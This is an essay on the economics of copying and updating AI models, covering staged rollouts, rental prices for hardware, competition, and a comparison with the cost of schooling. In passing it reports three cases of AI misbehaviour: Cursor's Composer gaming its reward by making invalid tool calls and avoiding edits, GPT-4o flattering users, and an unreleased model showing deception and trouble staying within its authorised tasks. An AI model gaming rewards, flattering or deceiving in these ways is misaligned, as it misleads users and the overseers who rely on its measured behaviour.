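Testing a new version on past accounts can show whether it gets the sums right, but not how shopkeepers will respond to it. So companies usually try a new version on a few real customers before giving it to the rest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new versions of ChatGPT. A candidate model first answered stored test questions. Experienced staff then talked to it, and OpenAI ran other tests for dangerous behaviour. If the candidate passed, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on similar groups of people at the same time. OpenAI measured how often each group gave a thumbs up, which answers people preferred side by side, and how much they used the model.

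The bookkeeping company could run the new version on 10 copies for a day, then on 100 for another day, and then on all 1,000. During those two days it would give up the extra 0.30 dollars an hour on 990 copies and then on 900, a total of 13,608 dollars. If the new version has a serious fault that takes a day to notice and costs 20 dollars an hour per copy to fix, that day would cost 480,000 dollars across the whole fleet, but only 4,800 dollars in the first 10 copies. The staged release is cheaper on average if the chance of such a fault is above about 3 percent.

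A small trial can reveal a disaster, but a 10 percent gain is hard to confirm with one. Ten shops produce ten sets of accounts a day, so they would take 157 days to produce the 1,565 needed. If the company splits all its shops evenly between the versions, each version closes 500 sets a day and the test takes four days. Four days is optimistic, because a shop with messy invoices on Monday will probably have them on Tuesday too. If results from the same shop on different days have a correlation of 0.2, the test takes a week.

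Big services can test a new copy on many people by giving it to a small share of their users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a trial on 1 percent of them would have covered 5 million people. The owner of a large fleet can therefore detect smaller improvements, and also gains more from each one.

### A coding assistant that changes every few hours

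Cursor replaces its models unusually often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on users' reactions. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and nothing when it makes no suggestion. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward is

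0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

The mathematics of this method requires users' reactions to the current version's suggestions. Once Cursor adjusts the weights, the reactions it has collected are to an earlier version, so it has to release the new version to users before it can work out the next adjustment. One round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In the 2012 argument, the owner spreads an improvement after somebody finds it, but here the spreading is part of how Cursor finds the next improvement.

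The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers gained mainly by having fewer bad suggestions to ignore. That may be worth a good deal to them, but the 28 percent figure doesn't measure how much.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, which writes and edits whole pieces of code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good.

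A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The change in waiting time is closest to the 10 percent in the original argument. If it came entirely from jobs occupying the hardware for less time, the same machines could do 1 / 0.897 = 1.115 times as many jobs. Cursor does not say how much of the change came from this, and a service can also cut waiting times by buying more machines. The improvements in quality are much smaller. If half of all edits previously stayed in the code, Cursor would need about 30,000 edits per version to detect a 2.28 percent rise, which is easy for a company with that many users but infeasible for the bookkeeping firm.

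Training on live feedback also gave Composer ways to score well without helping users. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making steadily fewer edits and changed the reward. A five-hour cycle spreads such tricks as quickly as real improvements, so the owner has to keep watching measures that the training does not reward.

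### When the new version is worse

OpenAI began sending an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that every copy reads. This reduced the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it started to restore the previous version. Loading a set of weights takes minutes, but the rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

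OpenAI had followed its usual steps. The stored tests looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response instead. A bigger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked a flattering model.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. A developer with five separate improvements of 2 percent has to test them together, because the combined improvement may not be 10 percent.

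Afterwards OpenAI decided that problems with a model's personality or honesty could block a release even when the A/B test looked good, and it planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some models. Both measures make bad updates less likely but also delay good ones.

Identical copies share the same faults. One human driver's misreading of a roadworks sign doesn't mean other drivers will misread it, but Waymo's driverless cars run common software, so if one car misreads a sign, the others probably will too. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several of them had driven into a construction closure. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Later that month, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. If every earlier version has the same fault, reverting to one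 doesn't help, and the owner can only restrict what the fleet does until someone writes a fix.

By Waymo's own analysis, the same cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. So a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a weakness that stops every car at once. Copying helps once a repair exists, because Waymo can then install it in every car.

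### Why some old copies stay in service

Sometimes the owner decides not to release the improved version at all. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in late September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra. At a rate of one 10 percent gain every two weeks, that is enough time for one to three gains. A forecast that counts only the time it takes to copy the weights leaves out this delay.

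Business customers may also test the new version themselves. A shop's accountant might have written instructions to suit how the old version behaves, or an auditor might want evidence that the new one files taxes correctly. For this reason, AI companies often let customers keep using the old version for a while.

How often should a customer switch? Suppose a shop pays 72 dollars a day for its copy, each new version is worth another 7.20 dollars a day to it, and new versions arrive every 14 days. Checking a version costs the shop 500 dollars. If it switches at every k-th version, it is on average (k − 1)/2 versions behind, and its daily cost is

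7.20 × (k − 1)/2 + 500 / (14k)

Switching to every new version costs about 35.70 dollars a day, all of it for checking. Switching to every third version is cheapest, at about 19 dollars a day. A shop that minimizes its costs therefore spends two thirds of its time on a version that the developer has already improved. Faster progress shortens the wait between switches, but the shop also skips more versions.

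Some jobs don't need the best model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as cheaper than Fable 5.1, up to 30 percent faster, and clearer in its writing. A customer of Fable 5.1 has little reason not to switch, which is the kind of replacement Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind. But the new model did not displace Anthropic's smaller ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks, Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work, and Haiku 5.5 for simple jobs in large volumes, such as sorting messages. The best version per dollar depends on the job, so an owner with many kinds of work ends up with several fleets, each with its own sequence of replacements.

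The model with the highest scores may also not do a particular employer's work well enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the models that failed Epoch AI's trial on staff work included the top two on its own capabilities index. Such an employer may have no use for a model that is 10 percent better if it still can't do the work well enough.

Finally, users can become attached to an old version, which can delay its replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had come to rely on the older model's warmth, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, though that still meant hundreds of thousands of people.

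## What happens to rivals, prices and hardware rents

An owner can replace a thousand of its own copies in one update, but a rival's older copies disappear only when running them is no longer profitable. Where everyone rents the same hardware, a 10 percent advantage can be enough to cause this.

### Outbidding the older version

Suppose many companies use the same model to do bookkeeping for small shops. Each copy finishes 10 jobs an hour at 20 cents each, so it earns $2.00 an hour, which is what its hardware costs to rent. Then some of the companies get a version that finishes 11 jobs an hour on the same hardware and earns $2.20 an hour.

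Those companies now make 20 cents an hour on every machine, so they want more. If no machines are idle, they have to offer a rent above 2.00. At 2.10, a new copy still makes 10 cents an hour and an old copy loses 10. The bidding can continue until the rent reaches 2.20, where new copies break even and old ones lose 20 cents an hour.

Even a company that owns its hardware does better to rent it out than to keep running the old version, once others will pay more for the machines than the old version earns. The company pays no rent, but if it uses an hour to earn 2.00 when others would pay 2.20 for that hour, it gives up 20 cents.

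How far the rent rises depends on how many companies have the new version. If only one has it, that company can win the machines by offering 2.01 and keep nearly the whole gain. The rent approaches 2.20 only when several companies have it and bid against each other. All of this assumes that hardware is scarce. If a quarter of the machines were idle, the new copies could run on those, and the old ones would keep running until the price of a job fell.

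### How the gain divides

If every machine runs the new version, the companies have 10 percent more jobs to sell, and they may have to cut the price to sell them. The size of the cut depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. With elasticity ε,

new price = 0.20 × 1.1<sup>−1/ε</sup>

| Elasticity | Price of a job, cents | New copy earns, dollars an hour | Old copy would earn | Difference |
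|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 19.1 | 2.10 | 1.91 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 20.0 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

If every company can use the new version for free, competition pushes the hardware rent to what a copy of that version earns. When the elasticity of demand is 1, that is 2.00 dollars, the same as before the improvement. The shops save 18 cents on every ten jobs, and the hardware owners gain nothing. When the elasticity is 0.5, better software makes the hardware worth less, because the shops don't want many more jobs even at a much lower price.

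A developer that controls the new version can charge up to the difference in the last column, since a company asked to pay more would go back to the old version. The rent then settles at what an old copy would earn. At an elasticity of 1, the developer collects 18 cents per machine-hour, the shops save 18 cents, and the hardware owners lose 18 cents.

Over time, the number of machines also changes. If manufacturers can supply a machine for the equivalent of 2.00 an hour, they will build more when the rent is higher and fewer when it is lower, so the rent returns to 2.00. Once rivals also have the new version, a job costs 2.00 / 11 = 18.2 cents whatever the elasticity. The shops then have the entire gain, because hardware owners can profit only while machines are scarce and the developer can profit only until rivals get the new version.

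### Growing by reinvestment

A better version spreads slowly if it has to pay for its own growth. Suppose each version spends everything it earns in one round on hardware for the next. Whatever the rent, 2.20 dollars buys 10 percent more hardware than 2.00, so the ratio of new copies to old ones grows by 10 percent a round. A version that starts with 1 percent of the hardware has a ratio of 1 to 99, and it reaches half after

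t = ln(99) / ln(1.1) = 48.2 rounds

After ten rounds it still has only 2.6 percent. Going from half to 99 percent takes another 48.

The length of a round matters as much as the number of rounds. With daily payments and rentals, 48 rounds take seven weeks, while with monthly ones they take four years. Roodman and Bye measured an average pace of one 10 percent gain every two weeks. At that pace, about a hundred better versions would appear in four years, so a version growing through monthly rounds would never get near half the market.

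A company that already runs half the market's copies can skip all 48 rounds by updating those copies. Investors can also shorten the wait for a small developer by lending it money to rent hardware that its earnings can't yet cover. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs among the causes of a rush for chips early that year.

### Hanson's copied workers

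In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson worked out where this competition might end, using the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to copy her if the copy will repay the cost of its computer from its wages. She agrees if the copy's life would still be worth living. She can keep agreeing as long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she would accept for a copy.

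A few lawyers who reason this way are enough to push pay for contract lawyers down to nearly the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept, provided they can't conspire to keep wages up. There are then more lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones lose their work, and copies of one person make up a large share of the profession. Hanson expected the lowest acceptable wage to fall too, because lenders would look for people willing to work for very little. Today's AI models don't negotiate wages, so the lowest price for their work is the cost of the hardware.

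Four years later Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the idea into a standard growth model. Total labour is the sum of human labour and the labour of machines that can do the same work. Investors keep buying machines until the return is no better than they could get elsewhere, which fixes what a machine earns:

wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a machine

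The formula includes the falling price because a buyer who waits gets a cheaper machine, so buying now has to earn enough to make up for that. If prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year. Adding interest of 5 percent gives 39.7 percent, so the wage for a machine that costs 30,000 dollars is about 11,900 dollars a year, or 1.36 dollars an hour if the machine never stops. Two years later the wage is 0.68 dollars an hour, and a person who does the same work has to accept the same pay.

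In Hanson's model, wages rise for a long time before they fall. While computers do only a few kinds of work, they make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can do nearly everything, wages start to fall with computer prices. Some workers' pay can still rise with the economy, such as when customers insist on being served by real people. Hanson assumed competitive markets, a steady interest rate, and machines that can be built instantly and never wear out. In his numerical example, reinvested output also makes the economy grow about ten times faster.

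In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson added that employers would train a few machines intensely and make many copies of the best. The first machine might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy only thousands, so the earliest successful minds would have a large advantage, and trillions of workers might be copies of a few originals. This part of his argument most resembles Muehlhauser and Salamon's.

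Gizmodo later quoted a fuller version of his wage rule, in which the wage for a type of job falls to the sum of the hardware rent, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. If training costs a million dollars and 1,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds 10 cents an hour to the wage. With 100,000 copies, it adds a tenth of a cent. The last term matters because two equally good rivals could push the price down to the hardware rent. Neither could then recover its training costs, and a company that expects this may never enter the market.

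### How far the wage would really fall

In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson (2000), Hal Finney raised a problem with the lawyer's decision. Each upload that copies itself lowers the wages of all the others, and it doesn't bear that cost. The uploads may therefore end up with an outcome none of them wanted.

This changes the prediction for AI fleets, because one owner may control all the copies. Suppose each copy in a market earns 4.00 dollars an hour, minus a tenth of a cent for every copy running, and hardware rents for 2.00 an hour. If anyone can add a copy, people will do so until there are 2,000 and each earns only enough to cover its rent. A single owner would stop at 1,000, because one more copy would bring in about 3.00 but reduce the other copies' earnings by about 1.00 in total, leaving nothing after rent. The table shows the results when several owners each choose their most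 profitable fleet size, given the others' fleets.

| Owners with equally good copies | Copies in total | Each copy earns, dollars an hour | Earnings per hardware dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1,333 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 1,800 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 2,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The first row matches the bookkeeping company in the original example. It can keep its ratio of 1.50 only if nobody else can run copies as good as its own. Hanson raised a similar possibility in 1994, writing that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make so they could recover the cost of training. He also expected piracy to be a serious problem, and thought that large families of similar minds would do worse in creative trades.

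The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, accepted Hanson's conclusion about wages but stressed that it depends on machines being cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work showed that current models are not such substitutes. Hanson's conclusion may still hold for separate tasks, such as entering invoices, where a model can do the whole job.

Caplan also thought Hanson made the future sound worse for humans than Hanson's own theory implies. He wrote at Econlib (2016) that the robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. This comparison is reassuring only for people who own shares, and Martin Ford had already noted in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) that in Hanson's account investment income has to make up for the lost wages. In Hanson's model, human incomes can rise quickly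 if people keep a constant fraction of all capital, but someone who lives only on wages gets poorer.

### Chip rents in 2025 and 2026

Hanson's formula predicts that the rent on a given type of computer will fall as better ones arrive. Rents for the H100 roughly followed that pattern until late 2025. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cites an index of H100 rents by the data firm Silicon Data that fell from 3.06 dollars an hour in September 2024 to 2.36 in June 2025, as hundreds of new providers entered the market. AI models were improving throughout those months, so rents can fall despite better software if enough new hardware arrives.

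Then rents began to rise. One-year H100 contracts went from a low of 1.70 dollars an hour in October 2025 to 2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Silicon Data's hourly figure rose from just under 2 dollars at the start of 2026 to nearly 3 in August, as reported in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The cloud company Nebius announced that it would raise its list price from 3.85 to 4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The three price levels differ so much because they are for different kinds of rental.

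Rents probably rose more for newer chips, though the sources disagree about how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100 and 120 percent for the newer B200. Silicon Data reports a smaller rise for the B200, from just under 5 dollars to between 5.50 and 5.80 by August. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised price of the newest group of chips rose from 2.12 dollars in November 2024 to 5.45 in November 2026. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from 1.35 to 1.60, and older ones fell from 1.77 to 1.06. The listings change from month to month, so some of the newest group's rise may come from more expensive chips joining it.

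Better AI was one cause. SemiAnalysis connects the shortage to demand for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's coding agent, and reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter. As in the rent example, more valuable software raised the price of hardware, but here across a whole industry. Supply was also tight, so rents would probably have risen somewhat even if the models had not improved. Memory chips were heading for four to five times their price of a year before, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres.

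Contracts also make the bidding much slower than in the example. Suppose one company signed a one-year chip rental contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and another signed at $2.35 the next March. The first runs an old version of the software that earns $2.00 an hour, so it makes 30 cents an hour. The second runs a new version that earns $2.20, so it loses 15 cents an hour. The worse software looks more profitable until the cheap contract ends. The first company would make more by subletting its chips at $2.35, as some renters were doing in early 2026. Others renewed their contracts instead, some for four years, which kept those chips off the market.

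SemiAnalysis argued that hardware rents could still rise much further if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. At that rate, buyers would be keeping 80 to 90 percent of the value. The firm uses these tools heavily, so its returns may be far higher than a typical company's.

### What happened when companies copied business processes

Companies were copying improvements through software long before language models. *Scale without Mass* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2007) examined how this affected competition. Muehlhauser and Salamon later used its CVS example in a footnote.

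In 2002 CVS was worried about losing customers. Its computers checked each prescription for drug safety about an hour before the requested pickup time, and then checked the insurance. The insurance check found problems with 17 percent of prescriptions, and staff could not fix most of them without the customer, who had already left. CVS moved the insurance check to when the customer dropped off the prescription. The order of the steps was built into its software, so CVS could make the change in more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year.

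Kmart had much less success copying Wal-Mart, whose systems quickly sent sales and stock data from every store to headquarters. In October 2000 Kmart announced a $1.7 billion plan to adopt many of the same processes. A year later it wrote off $130 million of distribution centres and computer systems, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy. Kmart could buy similar software, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80 percent of the cost of such a project goes into a firm's own practices and training.

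Their theory explains why copying can make an industry both more concentrated and less stable. Two firms compete in many cities, and the firm with lower costs in a city gets all its customers. Suppose firm A's best method is 5 cents cheaper than firm B's, but neither firm copies its methods perfectly, so the cost gap in any city can be up to 50 cents higher or lower. In a simplified version of the model, A then wins 55 percent of cities. If better software cuts that variation to 10 cents, A wins 75 percent, and at 5 cents or less it wins them all. With variation that low, B could take every city the next year by finding a method 5 cents cheaper than A's.

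The brokerage firm Charles Schwab had a lead of this kind. It offered all its customers online trades for $29.95 in January 1998, and by December it was worth more than Merrill Lynch, which managed nearly three times as much in client assets. Merrill launched its own online service in 1999, and by October 2005 Merrill was worth almost four times as much as Schwab.

Data on 61 American industries from 1987 to 2004 support the prediction about instability better than the one about concentration. In industries that used more IT, companies' rankings by sales changed more from year to year, and this difference grew after 1996. The main evidence on concentration comes from an analysis that gives more weight to industries with more employees. Before 1996, IT-heavy industries were concentrating more slowly than others, by 1.85 percentage points a year per unit on the study's scale of IT use. After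 1996 the difference shifted by 2.07 points, so they were then concentrating only about 0.2 points a year faster than others. Without the weighting, the shift was not statistically significant.

Greenstein, in *Comments on Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Sorell, Zhu*, was not persuaded that copying processes was a key driver of the results. The study used IT spending as a stand-in for copying, but firms were spending on IT for many reasons as the commercial web spread. Greenstein also objected to the phrase "scale without mass", because most of the cost of a new technology lies in what he calls co-invention, the work of adapting it to a particular use. The 500 dollars a shop spends checking each new bookkeeping model is a small co-invention cost, but it is enough to make the shop skip two versions out of three.

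Better data came later in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023), which used census records on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. Firms that spent 1 percent more on IT per worker had about 0.1 percent higher sales, and 0.056 percent more employees the next year. They also operated in more places, which is consistent with IT making a business easier to copy. Across 815 industries, those where IT spending grew faster also became concentrated faster.

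To test whether IT caused the growth, the researchers predicted each firm's IT spending from the share of desk workers in its industry. They found that 1 percent more IT spending raised sales by about 0.65 percent and had no significant effect on employment. The effect on sales is more than six times the first estimate, so its size is very uncertain. The test also assumes that nothing else raised sales in industries with many desk jobs. A later version by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) adds a model in which a firm copies the routines of its most efficient establishment to all the others, which is close to what an AI owner does with its best copy.

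### How rivals get the improvement

Greenstein pointed out that know-how also moves between firms through consultants, software suppliers, open-source projects and staff who change jobs. AI developers face all of these, as well as distillation, which lets a rival copy some of a model's skill without access to its weights.

To distil a model, the rival sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. SemiAnalysis was paying about 5 dollars per million tokens in spring 2026. At that price, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost 10,000 dollars. If the developer spent a million dollars on the improvement, the rival gets training material for 1 percent of that, though it still has to pay for its own training run.

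Distillation passes on only what can be seen in the answers. If a new version handles credit notes better, a rival can learn how from its answers. But if it does the same work on 10 percent less hardware, its answers look the same as before, so the rival can't learn from them how to use less hardware. An outsider also can't normally use the token-by-token method that MiMo-V2.5-Pro's developers used to combine their own specialist models, because the teacher model has to score every token the student writes.

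Rivals can learn how to save on hardware from published research. Any company can now build a faster loader like the one Yuan and colleagues described in 2026. In March, Cursor also published its method for training on users' reactions. A rival can copy the method but would need its own users to supply the reactions. An engineer who moves to a competitor can bring knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed, even without taking the weights or the data.

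Some developers give the whole improvement away. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, anyone with enough hardware could run copies of it. This matches the case in the rent example where everyone can bid with the new version, so the gain goes to hardware owners and buyers. According to SemiAnalysis, the rapid adoption of open models in late 2025 was one of the first signs of the demand that stopped H100 rents from falling.

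Whether an improvement is worth making can depend on how long rivals take to catch up. The bookkeeping company's 10 percent gain was worth 300 dollars an hour. If the improvement cost a million dollars and rivals matched it after three months, forcing the company to pass the whole gain on to customers, the company would have earned back only 657,000 dollars. If rivals took six months, it would have earned 1.3 million. But six months is a long lead, because at the fastest pace Roodman and Bye measured, it leaves time for more than twenty further gains of 10 percent.

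## Comparing the cost with that of educating people

The bookkeeping company's 10 percent gain came from a better model. One more year of school raises a person's earnings by a similar percentage, so a forecaster can put a dollar figure on Muehlhauser and Salamon's contrast between software and education.

### What a year of school adds to earnings

Psacharopoulos and Patrinos, in *Returns to investment in education*, used 1,120 estimates from 139 countries and found that the average return to a year of school was about 9 percent and had been stable for decades.

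Many such figures compare people who left school at different ages, but those who stayed longer may have already been more able or richer. Better studies use an outside event, such as a rise in the school-leaving age, that kept some people in school whatever their ability. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025), in *Causal Returns to Education*, collected 182 estimates of this kind, which average 9.7 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for simple comparisons from the same studies. One explanation for the higher figure is that reforms mostly affect people who would have left early, and who may gain more than average by staying. The updated version, *Causal returns to education* (2026), puts the return at about 10 percent.

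Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, think the true return to education is 0 to 3 percent. The 79 estimates they collected from changes in school-leaving ages and child labour laws averaged 8.2 percent. The less precise studies reported larger returns, as would happen if researchers or journals dropped results that were not statistically significant. Extending that pattern to a perfectly precise study gave a return of about 3 percent. Nearly a quarter of the estimates were between 0 and 4 percent but few were below zero, so Clark and Nielsen inferred that many negative results were never published.

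Crawfurd (2026) reanalysed Clark and Nielsen's data in a comment also titled *The Returns to Education*. Giving precise studies more weight, as is standard, raised the 3 percent estimate to 6.5 percent. Most other corrections for missing studies gave 5 to 6 percent, though one method's recommended version, which ignores precision, gave 2.6 percent. Crawfurd has the better case, because Clark and Nielsen's lowest figures depend on assuming that the estimates should form a single bell curve. Returns differ between countries and reforms, so there is little reason to expect one.

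If a year of school adds 10 percent, a person needs about one year to match the improved model. At 6 percent it takes 1.6 years, and at 3 percent it takes more than three years.

A year of school could raise someone's pay without teaching them anything that increases their output, if employers treat a diploma as a sign of ability and diligence. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos think skills matter more than this signal. They cite one study in which the diploma itself added little to wages, and another in which cuts to university coursework lowered wages.

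### Indonesia's new schools

Between 1973 and 1979, Indonesia used part of its oil revenue to build 61,807 primary schools, roughly doubling the number it had. Each had places for 120 pupils and three teachers. The government planned more schools for districts where more children were out of school. Esther Duflo, in *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia* (2001), used this programme to measure how schooling affects wages.

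A man's exposure to the programme depended on where and when he was born. Boys aged 12 or older in 1974 were mostly too old to benefit, while those aged 2 to 6 could spend all their primary years in a new school. Duflo compared these groups in a 1995 survey, first dividing the regions into those that got many new schools and those that got few. These are the average years of education for men who earned a wage:

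| Age in 1974 | Many new schools | Few new schools |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 17 | 8.02 | 9.40 |
| 2 to 6 | 8.49 | 9.76 |
| Increase | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Education rose everywhere, but by 0.12 years more where the government built more schools (the rounded figures in the table give 0.11). Wages rose by about 2.6 percent more there. Taken at face value, that is a return of over 20 percent per year of schooling, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

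Duflo therefore used the exact number of schools planned for each district. Among wage earners, one new school per 1,000 children added 0.20 to 0.26 years of education and 1.5 to 2.7 percent to hourly wages, depending on what else the calculation allowed for. Dividing the wage gain by the education gain gives the return to one year:

0.0147 / 0.196 = 7.5 percent, or 0.0270 / 0.259 = 10.4 percent

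A version that treats each birth year separately gives the study's main range, 6.8 to 10.6 percent. These estimates assume that, without the schools, education would have risen equally fast in both kinds of district. To check this, Duflo compared men aged 12 to 17 in 1974 with men aged 18 to 24. The schools could not have helped either group much, and she found that education rose by almost the same amount from the older group to the younger in both kinds of district.

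Roodman (2022), in a comment with the same main title, rebuilt the data from the original government publications and found copying errors in the school counts for about 10 percent of districts. He corrected them, allowed for similarities among men from the same district, and varied two choices that the original study had not explained. The main estimates shrank, and some of the uncertainty ranges for the return to schooling became infinitely wide. But more boys began finishing primary school in the districts with more new schools, and the timing fit the school construction. Roodman still thinks the most likely explanation is that the schools raised education and education raised wages, though with less confidence than the original study suggested. The Indonesian evidence therefore supports a positive return to schooling but can't establish whether it is 5 percent or 10 percent.

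### The break-even point

Suppose it costs *c* to raise one person's output by 10 percent. Improving a model by 10 percent costs *R* once, plus a small amount *k* to give each AI worker the new version. For a workforce of N, the model is cheaper when

R + Nk < Nc, or N > R / (c − k)

Ten minutes of loading on hardware that rents for 2 dollars an hour costs 33 cents, so *k* hardly matters and the break-even point is close to *R*/*c*. If *R* is 500 million dollars and *c* is 20,000, the model is cheaper above 25,000 workers. Spending 500 dollars per worker to check the new version, as the shops did, would raise the break-even point only to 25,641.

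Published estimates of AI development costs give a sense of a realistic *R*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, including about 500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive single training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

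The final runs depended on the experiments, so 500 million dollars is too little for a year's progress. At the 13-fold annual pace that Roodman and Bye measured, however, a year's progress equals 27 successive gains of 10 percent, so 5 billion dollars works out at about 185 million for each gain. The true cost is probably higher, because that pace reflects the best value available across the whole industry, and no single budget paid for all of that progress. Epoch AI notes that a rival who learns what worked can skip much of the exploration, so a follower may pay much less.

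For *c*, OECD's *Education financing* gives average yearly spending of 11,900 dollars for a primary pupil, 13,300 for a secondary pupil and 20,500 for a student in higher education. In the OECD's figures by country, government spending alone ranges from under 5,000 dollars per student in higher education in Chile and Mexico to over 25,000 in Norway and Switzerland. Global Campaign for Education's *Profound inequalities in investment per student* reports that total spending in many low-income countries is barely a few hundred dollars per student.

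Duflo's cost data give an even lower figure. In 1973 an Indonesian teacher earned 363 dollars a year, at 1990 prices, and other running costs added a quarter, so three teachers for 120 pupils cost 3 × 363 × 1.25 / 120 = 11.30 dollars per pupil. A school cost about 8,450 dollars to build and lasted 20 years, which adds 3.50 dollars per pupil per year. A year of school therefore cost about 15 dollars per pupil.

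An adult student also gives up wages, so if a university student could have earned 30,000 dollars that year, *c* rises from 20,500 to 50,500 dollars. The table assumes that one year of school adds 10 percent. The lowest *R* in the table is the million dollars that the bookkeeping company's improvement cost.

| Cost of one person's year, *c* | R = $1 million | R = $500 million | R = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
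| $15 (Indonesia in 1973) | 67,000 workers | 33 million | 333 million |
| $300 (a low-income country) | 3,300 | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| $13,300 (OECD secondary school) | 75 | 38,000 | 376,000 |
| $20,500 (OECD higher education) | 49 | 24,000 | 244,000 |
| $50,500 (the same, with lost wages) | 20 | 9,900 | 99,000 |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had hardware for perhaps 12.5 million workers. That is above the break-even point in all but three cells of the table, two of them in the Indonesian row. Spread over that many workers, 500 million dollars is 40 dollars each, less than the average OECD country spends on a university student in a day. A lower return to schooling would reduce the break-even point. If a year of schooling adds 6 percent, the break-even point of 25,000 falls to about 15,000, because each person needs more than a year and a half of schooling for the same gain.

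### Hardware and wages

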